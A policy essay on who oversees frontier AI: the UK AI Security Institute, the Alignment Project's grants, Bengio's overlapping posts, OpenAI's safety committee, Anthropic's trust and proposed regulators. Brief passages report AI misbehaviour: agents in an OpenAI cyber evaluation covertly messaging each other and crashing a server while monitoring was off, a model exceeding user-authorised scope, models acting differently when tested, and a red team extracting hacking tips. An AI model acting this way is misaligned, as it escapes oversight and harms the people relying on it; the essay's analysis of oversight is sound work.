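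Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. In 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers under three research directors: Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. Irving is an alignment researcher. In 2018 he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. Summerfield came from cognitive neuroscience and Gal from machine learning.

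By 2026 the institute had roughly 100 employees, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is a lot for a British official, but some turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the work a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. The institute can afford to replace them because its annual budget is about £66 million, several times that of its American counterpart, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

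Some recruits have also given up money to be independent. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

Most of the people in overall charge have not been alignment researchers. Adam Beaumont, the interim director earlier in 2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, director by September, had advised Sunak on AI. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from AI governance, which would not count under the rule used earlier for the EU's panel. But Leung helped build the institute's technical research, so a narrow qualification clause for its leaders might have excluded someone useful.

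Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and would take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had yet to choose a new adviser. Leung had been able to take the institute's findings straight to him, but her successor as adviser might be someone who had never worked at the institute.

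### What companies must give the institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No act of Parliament sets its duties or staffing requirements. Ministers can therefore expand it quickly, but they could also abandon its alignment research without asking Parliament.

In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but nobody is responsible for approving the general-purpose model underneath it.

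In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, concluded that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that no British regulator can test a model before release or block it, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Even when companies cooperate, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, The Indian Express reports. This is a serious gap for alignment work because training records could reveal hidden cheating that a test of the finished model misses.

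### What happened after the Mythos test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Around that time, the institute also reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

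The findings reached ministers quickly. On 15 April, science secretary Liz Kendall and Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models could do hacking work that previously required rare expertise. The government's announcement of the letter, reproduced in WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited the institute's analysis of Mythos.

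The documented result was a public warning, which placed no new duty on Anthropic. The company had restricted Mythos before the institute published anything, so the findings cannot explain that decision. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre issued his own warning at the same time, and ministers might have written theirs without the institute's test. But the institute gave them evidence about a model that almost nobody else in Britain could examine.

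There is some evidence that developers make changes, but it comes mainly from the testers. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says companies try to fix the faults his team reports. The team simulates attacks on models, and it took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Both this work and the Mythos test covered what people could do with a model, not whether the model pursues what they intend. The institute also studies whether models behave differently when they detect a test, but the public record does not connect that work to a particular decision by a minister or developer.

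The arrangement became less reliable in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, although American testers had it. De Zoete told MPs that nobody outside the United States had received the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports no confirmation from either company and notes that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. By October the institute again had early access to major American models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Better researchers could not have prevented the interruption, because the decision was up to companies and officials in another country.

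A House of Commons committee has proposed a separate regulator to fill this gap. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

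Keeping the two bodies apart may make a company more willing to show the tester a fault, because the tester cannot punish the company for it. But the regulator would still need some alignment expertise to judge the evidence, and would have to compete with the institute for the same people. The regulator may also be a long way off. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

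### Who chooses the Alignment Project's grants

The institute also funds alignment research at other organisations. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown from £15 million to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are among the other backers.

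The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 applications for the first round and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

The fund also has an advisory board, whose named members are Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. The UK government said at the launch that this board would guide the project. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out, and OpenAI became a funder seven months later. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process. The published procedure, in which reviewers choose the projects, is consistent with that, but outsiders cannot check what anyone said in private.

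Bengio's position is more complicated because one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design.

### One adviser in several posts

In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) asks who checks how Bengio's positions affect one another. Kahl says this is a question for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Some of the positions carry much more power than others.

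| Post | Who chose him | What he can do, or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | British ministers | Set its final scope and pick its writers and senior advisers |
| Adviser to the Alignment Project | The British government | Advise on direction, with no say over individual grants |
| Leader of a project the fund supports | Reviewers and a moderation board chose the project | Direct research under a grant to LawZero |
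| Member of the EU's Scientific Panel | European Commission | Cast one of 60 votes |
| Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel | The panel's members | Help to lead its assessments |

Kahl's first example is a contract to support the International AI Safety Report, a research survey that Bengio chaired for the British government. The official notice confirms Kahl's account. In April 2025 DSIT announced that it would pay Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, £720,000 without a competition. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) gives two main reasons: the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, so his own institute should employ them, and Mila had the technical knowledge to recruit them. The money was for specialist writers and support such as design and proofreading, and the notice lists no fee for Bengio.

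Mila had also received £200,000 for the first report, again without competition, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The justification is partly circular, because ministers chose the chair and then cited that choice as a reason to choose Mila. The arrangement was still practical, because writers who worked for the ministry would have answered to the government whose policies their findings might call into question.

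The notice records that DSIT assessed possible conflicts of interest, but not what it found. Kahl reports that when a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that procurement law required only confirmation that officials had done one. The minister defended the procedure, but outsiders still cannot judge the result.

A second question, in October 2026, concerned LawZero. According to Kahl, the government answered that the grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". Keeping the board out of these decisions is an important safeguard, and it fits the institute's description of how reviewers picked the winners. Kahl says the government did not address which interests board members had declared or whether any had stood aside, though the question covered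 both.

The remaining concern is whether Bengio helped choose the topics. If an adviser recommends that a fund favour AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals, reviewers could apply the criteria fairly and still give high marks to the adviser's own project. Nothing public shows that this happened. The institute published its first call for proposals on the day the government announced the board, so Bengio could have shaped the call only if officials had consulted him beforehand. Kahl found no public information on whether they had.

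Kahl notes that Bengio chairs the group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and The Alignment Project lists that institute among its backers. Bengio therefore advises one of the funders, advises the fund and leads work that the fund pays for. A British grant panel could easily overlook the Canadian connection, and each government might reasonably approve its own part of the arrangement without asking about the rest.

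This problem also affects people who aren't alignment researchers. Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of the 2023 taskforce's advisory board, now chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee objected to his plan to keep that post while taking a senior job at Anthropic. The committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had done. ARIA and Anthropic also both back the Alignment Project. Clifford's case is easier to judge than Bengio's because Anthropic is a company with money at stake, while Bengio's main tie is to a non-profit that shares his view of which research is promising.

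### Who sits on the international panels

The International AI Safety Report originated at the Bletchley Park summit, where governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* describes how Britain, as host, asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat.

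Governments nominate the members of an expert advisory panel, which comments on drafts. For the first full report, the panel had representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio, the chair, chose the writers and senior advisers himself. Nomination gives each country a voice but does not guarantee that any of the nominees understand alignment. The chair can choose people who do, though this relies on one person's judgement of who is good.

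At least four people in central positions on the first full report would count as alignment researchers under the rule used for the EU's panel: Bengio, who chaired it, Sören Mindermann, its scientific lead, and two of its writers, Stephen Casper and Mantas Mazeika. The senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many predictions of catastrophe, so Bengio did not choose only people who shared his outlook. But no rule required him to include alignment researchers or people with other outlooks, and another chair could choose very differently.

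The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has firmer rules. Anyone could apply, but the selection had to balance regions and genders, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Kahl, and officials assessed their interests before nominating anyone, agreeing in some cases that a member would stay out of certain work. The secretary-general proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

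At least one of the 40 members, Bengio, does alignment research, but the panel doesn't require a minimum number of alignment researchers. If these researchers are concentrated in America and Britain, the limit of two members per nationality restricts the choice of them more than the choice of experts in many other subjects. The EU's rule is looser, since it did not stop the Commission from giving several of the outsiders' places to one nationality. But the UN panel also has to consider AI's effects on jobs, inequality and development, and an alignment researcher may know no more about these than any other well-read scientist.

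Neither the Report nor the UN panel can demand a company's records or start an investigation. Both describe the evidence without recommending policies to governments, so their influence depends on who uses their findings. According to Westminster Brief, a peer cited the second report in the House of Lords on the day it came out, describing it as the work of 100 experts from 30 countries. A minister who doubted a company's safety tests could cite the report in the same way, and it would be harder to dismiss than one adviser's opinion.

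That authority could also mislead a minister into treating the same warning from the Report, the UN panel and the EU's panel as three separate confirmations. Bengio has chaired the first, co-chairs the second and sits on the third. Agreement among the three would still mean something, because their memberships and procedures differ.

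## The boards of AI companies

A company's directors can demand its records and delay its models, which none of the international panels can do. OpenAI has put an alignment researcher on a committee that can halt its releases, although nothing required it to. At Anthropic, a group of trustees elects most of the directors. Anthropic lists AI safety among the fields it wants trustees to know, but in late October 2026 none of the four trustees was an alignment researcher.

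### OpenAI's two boards

Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards. One runs OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. The other board runs the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI Group and has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both.

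The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power would be useful to an alignment researcher who distrusts a reassuring test result, since that doubt might not be enough for the EU's panel to issue an alert.

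Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives everything its directors receive about safety and security. No outside adviser described so far has had comparable access.

The approval right rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company. Nearly the same people run both, so they could agree to weaken it. They would have to send any material amendment to California's attorney general and give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

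### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI made these commitments so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object to its restructuring. The commitments require a committee with real power but don't require its members to know anything about AI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names Kolter as the first chair and sets no qualifications for his successors. The California memorandum specifies expertise only for the outside lawyers who train directors in their legal duties. It also lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but to review transactions such as a change of control, not the safety of a model.

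OpenAI could therefore replace Kolter with a banker without breaking its promises. A qualification clause would have been easy for OpenAI to accept in 2025, when Kolter, a machine-learning professor, already held the chair.

An independence rule did more to create an opening for an expert, because it required at least one director besides Kolter to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's within a year of the restructuring. In a September review of the agreements by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not yet named such a director. The two directors OpenAI added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The campaign urged OpenAI to pick someone with expertise in safety oversight as well as philanthropy.

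### Christiano's seat

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano that month. The OpenAI Foundation said that he joined its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards as a director. The Foundation's description is more precise, and the arrangement it describes would satisfy the independence rule.

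When Christiano tested models for the US government, he could only advise. He now belongs to a committee that can stop a release, which is a stronger position than any of the alignment researchers on the EU's panel has. But his appointment was discretionary, the least secure of the routes described at the start, and OpenAI has no duty to choose another alignment researcher when he leaves.

He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, which gives him an advantage in questioning its staff. He may also be assessing models that depend partly on his own ideas about training. The Foundation's announcement doesn't mention his pay or whether he still owns shares in OpenAI. A public declaration like the one the EU requires of its panel members would show whether he still owns shares.

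The appointment also limits what Christiano can do for the federal testing centre, where he is still an adviser. He will stay out of all OpenAI matters there and, more significantly, out of all model evaluations. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees and advised Britain's taskforce. If four organisations each had to reserve a seat for an alignment expert, they couldn't all rely on the same person.

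### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence of the committee's influence comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed a model many other times without a formal decision, and that nobody had pushed back.

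The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported during the restructuring that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The two delays are some evidence that it had, but the campaign's review found no details of when or why the committee had asked for them. The testimony would be true whether the committee had postponed a launch for a week to finish some paperwork or had postponed it after catching a model deceiving its testers.

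The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder case for the committee, whose clearest power is over releases, because the models involved were still in internal testing. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

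The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could probably have intervened. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. The committee's members work part-time. The campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the company must supply the people the Foundation reasonably needs. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

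An alignment researcher who had seen the agents' messages in May might well have understood them. But someone would first have had to pick those messages out of everything else happening inside OpenAI and send them to the committee. That is a job for staff who watch the tests, and putting an alignment researcher on the committee is a poor substitute for their work.

The decision closest to Christiano's expertise concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised, which is an alignment failure by almost any definition.

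The decision is recorded as OpenAI's. The committee may have ordered it, or managers may have made it and told the committee later. Christiano's appointment in the same month is not evidence that he influenced the outcome. A clear failure in the company's own tests might have stopped the release even if no one on the committee had alignment expertise. His expertise would matter more when the tests looked good to others but he doubted them.

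### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic gives outsiders influence over its board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has places for five trustees, who hold no shares of their own in the company. They control its Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets them elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust could at first elect only one of five directors, and that this number would rise to three over time or as the company raised money. The trust now has the right to elect four of seven.

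Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets one-year terms for trustees and has them elect their own successors. In practice, they consult Anthropic when they do.

Unlike OpenAI's commitments, Anthropic's description of the trust mentions AI safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, says the trust is meant to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". This describes the group as a whole, so it doesn't clearly reserve a place for an expert in any one of these fields, and "AI safety" could cover people who have never studied alignment. The first trustees included Christiano. The table lists the four trustees Kahn (2026) named on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

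| Trustee | Background | Closest field on Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Social enterprise |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security | National security |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Public policy |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defence and technology | National security |

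AI safety is the one field on the list with no obvious representative. Stubbs comes closest. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question. He should be good at judging whether a test supports a company's conclusion, but he would still need someone to explain how a model can learn to pass the test without behaving as intended.

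The trustees could appoint an alignment researcher to the fifth seat. It became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had been a trustee since January. Nothing suggests that he was lenient while he served, but a trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The studies of SEC lawyers described earlier offer limited reassurance, because those lawyers mostly left to work for law firms rather than for a company they had overseen.

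### From the trust to a release

Even a trust full of alignment researchers could not directly stop a model's launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing on 19 November, adds that the trust does not set strategy or manage the company day to day. The trustees can advise the company's leaders and replace directors who ignore them, but replacing a board is slow, and a launch may be days away.

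The trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. As chief executive, Dario Amodei had the deciding vote in a tie, so he would have settled the matter if the board had split along those lines over a release.

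HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator's summary, suggests that the problem could continue after the vacancy is filled. It reports that the trust can appoint only three directors by itself and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint a fourth. It also reports that the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei sits on it. If the summary is right, the trust could nominate an alignment researcher for the decisive fourth seat and the founders could block the appointment.

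The founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports that description, but even a trust that guarded only against ordinary misconduct could make it harder for managers to hide a safety problem.

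The Standard names two members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful knowledge of how a company tests a dangerous product and answers to a regulator, but neither man is known for research on AI. Dario Amodei probably knows the most about alignment of any director, but he is the person the others are supposed to oversee. Another founder, Christopher Olah, leads the company's research on how models work internally.

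Anthropic therefore has plenty of alignment expertise near the top, but the people who have it are its founders, who each own about 240 million shares, worth tens of billions of dollars at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing. OpenAI's directors have less of this expertise, but Christiano does not run the company whose models he reviews.

### Google, Meta and the White House Accord

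Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have no body like OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust. Shareholders elect the directors of both companies, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could decide by himself whether to put an alignment researcher on its board.

Both companies did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord provides for a board committee and an external auditor. El Cronista describes it as calling for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave. Model behavior is the main subject of alignment research, but El Cronista's account mentions no qualifications for the people who would check it. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force. As of early October, nothing the White House had released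 gave its new Super Intelligence Force a role in enforcing the accord.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both satisfy a promise to have a committee by pointing to their existing committees, even though one includes Christiano and Kolter and the other consists of a drug-company executive and a former official. Anthropic's committee appeared in its filing four weeks after the signing, but that doesn't show that the accord led the company to create it.

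The auditor requirement has a similar gap. As in Illinois, a firm could confirm that a company had run its safety tests without being able to judge the tests themselves. California's new laws at least require outside assessors to have relevant expertise, though they don't specify the details.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to host embedded evaluators, third-party testers who would work within the company. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Being a third party only means that an evaluator isn't employed by the company, so a security specialist with no alignment experience could be one.

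The companies have announced both pledges, but that alone should not count as carrying them out. When Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's filing on 28 October, he still described the evaluators as a future step. He also reported that Anthropic would not slow its development of new models unless the rest of the industry did the same.

If the evaluators get proper access, they could see things that directors and outside laboratories miss. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A director would probably learn of such a gap only if managers reported it, but an evaluator in the building could check for it before the test began. She could also look at training records, which Britain's institute does not receive. Finding a problem would not give her the power to stop the test, so she would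 need a quick way to reach someone like Kolter and the company's permission to use it.

### Duties, pay and confidentiality

OpenAI's commitments are meant to free its directors from the duty to shareholders that may have encouraged risk-taking at banks. On safety and security, its company directors must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. If a delay for safety would lose revenue, an Anthropic director could therefore lawfully give that loss some weight, but an OpenAI director could not.

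The mission still leaves a lot to interpretation, since a director could honestly believe that humanity benefits from an early release. The Foundation's stake in the company is also worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, and pays for its work on curing diseases. Kolter and Christiano don't own that stake, but a long delay could reduce what their organisation has to give away, and a director who cares about the grants may find that hard to ignore completely.

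Anthropic keeps its trustees financially independent by giving them no equity, but the directors they choose can have a financial interest in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust appointed to the board, had 9,410 shares through his stock awards. A charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and Liddell was considering a $3 million purchase. Any profit in Hastings's fund would go to charity, and $3 million may not matter much to Liddell. Still, the trust's members cannot own shares, and they have less reason to expect independence from directors who do.

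Confidentiality is harder to avoid. The public knows about the committee's two formal delays only because Musk sued and Kolter had to testify. Directors generally have to protect their company's secrets, so one who loses an argument about a dangerous model can resign but may not be free to explain why. A director who went to Congress, as a dissenting commissioner did over Fermi 1, would take a legal risk.

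A researcher who joins a board gives up some freedom to warn people outside it. The Foundation praised Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. He will now know far more about OpenAI's safeguards but be less free to discuss them publicly. This is worthwhile if the committee acts on his objections. If it doesn't, the public may lose a well-informed critic and never learn that he objected.

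As a partial remedy, Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee has required changes or delayed a model. OpenAI could do this without revealing technical secrets, in the report on its mission that it must publish at least once a year. The report would not show which member had persuaded the others, so the value of one researcher's seat would remain hard to measure.

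## Designs for making expertise count

Paul Christiano can help stop an OpenAI release, but only while OpenAI wants him on its committee. Several proposals for public regulators would instead give experts powers set by law. The proposals differ in where the experts sit, what they can compel and who can remove them.

### An agency of specialists

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed an American agency with a Board of Governors to make the rules and a certification staff to decide whether particular AI systems met them. Experts in AI would make the decisions in both bodies. The executive would appoint the board with the legislature's approval, and the agency would hire a mix of specialists that reflected current trends in AI research.

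The board would publish standards on matters such as physical harm, human control and "goal alignment". Alignment researchers would be natural recruits, although the proposal reserves no posts for them. A developer seeking a certificate would have to hand over its source code, test results and anything else relevant to safety. The staff would then run their own tests, and could limit the certificate to certain uses.

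The agency could not ban a system, so a company could still sell an uncertified one. But the company would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. The experts' power over a developer therefore depends on how much certification reduces the developer's liability.

Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and victims could prove negligence in a quarter of such cases. The developer's expected liability is $20 million without a certificate and $5 million with one, so it would accept up to $15 million in fees and delay costs to get certified. If meeting the staff's demands would cost $30 million, the developer would do better to ignore them and go uncertified. The incentive is weakest for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than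 it owns. Scherer accepts that a catastrophic risk might call for compulsory approval, as for new drugs.

Scherer also argues that an agency should have many experts, since better-informed colleagues would soon sideline a charlatan who joined the policymaking body. A board with a single seat reserved for an alignment expert lacks this protection, because nobody else on it could tell a good alignment researcher from a bad one. Specialist staff could, which is a reason to have both the reserved seat and the staff.

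### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose moving most of the technical work out of government. Gillian Hadfield is one of the four advisers Newsom appointed, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would cover. They first described the scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and published a revised version in 2026.

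One proposal for licensing private regulators argues that governments lack the skill to turn a goal such as "safe" into working requirements, and that industry standards bodies have more skill but were not elected to decide how much safety to trade for other things. Under this proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private organisations to work out how to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these licensed firms, which could set requirements and collect fines. The government would audit the firms and could suspend, restrict or revoke their licences.

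Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns biological weapons. An expert group inside the licensing agency would assess firms that attack models to find their weaknesses. A firm's work would have to justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not use a model to help make certain toxins. The group would decide what counted as high confidence, and could raise the standard as methods improved. A similar group could assess whether a firm's tests ruled out, with high confidence, the possibility that a model behaved well only because it had detected that it was being tested.

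The developer could replace a strict firm with a more lenient one. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch, because competition would push firms to find cheaper and better methods. They expect firms to compete on cost rather than leniency, since a firm that missed the government's targets would lose its licence.

Judging private overseers by their results works best when failures are frequent enough to count, as with accidents involving self-driving cars. Suppose instead that two firms each oversee ten advanced models. Each model overseen by the first firm has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure in a year, and each overseen by the second has a 3 per cent chance. In about two years out of three, neither firm would have a failure. The licensing agency would therefore have to judge the firms' methods, and it would need its own experts to do so, as California's agency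 will. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning against leaving private overseers unsupervised.

Competition also requires enough customers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. One of their examples has seven licensed firms, more than the six companies that signed the White House accord. California's SB 813 has the additional problem that developers don't have to hire a verifier.

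### Mixed boards and panels that can start a review

A legislature that doesn't want experts to decide how much risk the public should accept could appoint a board with mixed backgrounds and keep most of the specialists on the staff, roughly as the NTSB does. The staff would test models, and the board would decide what to do about the results. But a manager could soften a finding before the board saw it. To prevent this, the law could let any senior evaluator put a finding directly on the board's agenda and require the board to answer it in writing before approving a release.

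An independent panel could instead watch the regulator from outside. The EU's panel can send the AI Office an alert, but the Office can close it without explanation. Under a stronger design, the regulator would still make the decision, but any three of a panel's nine members could require it to examine a model within a month and publish its conclusion.

A low threshold for starting a review protects a minority that has noticed a problem, but it makes false alarms more likely. If each review occupied four staff for a month, ten reviews a year would use more than a quarter of the time of a staff of twelve. Requiring a majority vote would reduce that burden, but the experts would again have to persuade members from other fields.

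Two proposals from 2026, described earlier, complete the comparison.

| Design | Where the expert sits | What the expert can compel | Who can remove the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's agency | On the board and the certification staff | Disclosure and tests, if the developer wants a certificate | Depends on the law that creates the agency; managers for staff |
| Regulatory markets | In licensed firms and the licensing agency | Firms can set requirements and collect fines; the agency can revoke a firm's licence | The developer, by switching firms; the government, by revoking a licence |
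| Specialist staff under a mixed board | Mostly on the staff | A written answer from the board | Managers, within employment law |
| Panel that can start a review | Outside the regulator | A review and a published conclusion | Whoever appoints the panel, when terms end |
| House of Commons committee's regulator | At the AI Security Institute and the new regulator | The regulator could pause training or prohibit a release | The ministry for the institute's staff; the regulator's law would have to settle the rest |
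| Embedded evaluators | Inside the AI company | Nothing, unless the company agrees | The company, by ending the arrangement |

The strongest powers in the table belong to organisations rather than individuals. A specialist at the proposed British regulator could help prohibit a release, but only if the regulator's leaders agreed.

### Supporting rules

All of these designs fail if the job goes to someone unqualified, or if a qualified appointee can't do it. A testable definition of expertise, based on the candidate's past work, addresses the first problem. Two officials reading the same record should then agree on whether the candidate qualifies. They might not have agreed under SB 1047, which left the phrase "artificial intelligence safety" undefined.

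A minister who wants different advice can still interpret a good definition of expertise too loosely, as happened with the American vaccine committee. This is harder when scientific bodies nominate candidates, especially if the minister must choose from their list. The American president does not have to do so for the nuclear weapons board. However, a binding list gives more influence to the scientists who write it, and they may favour people who think as they do.

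Fixed terms, with removal only for cause, protect an expert who gives unwelcome advice. A single long term gives more protection than a short renewable one, because an expert who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the minister. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* has made limits on removal much less reliable, so legislators there also need rules that work after a dismissal.

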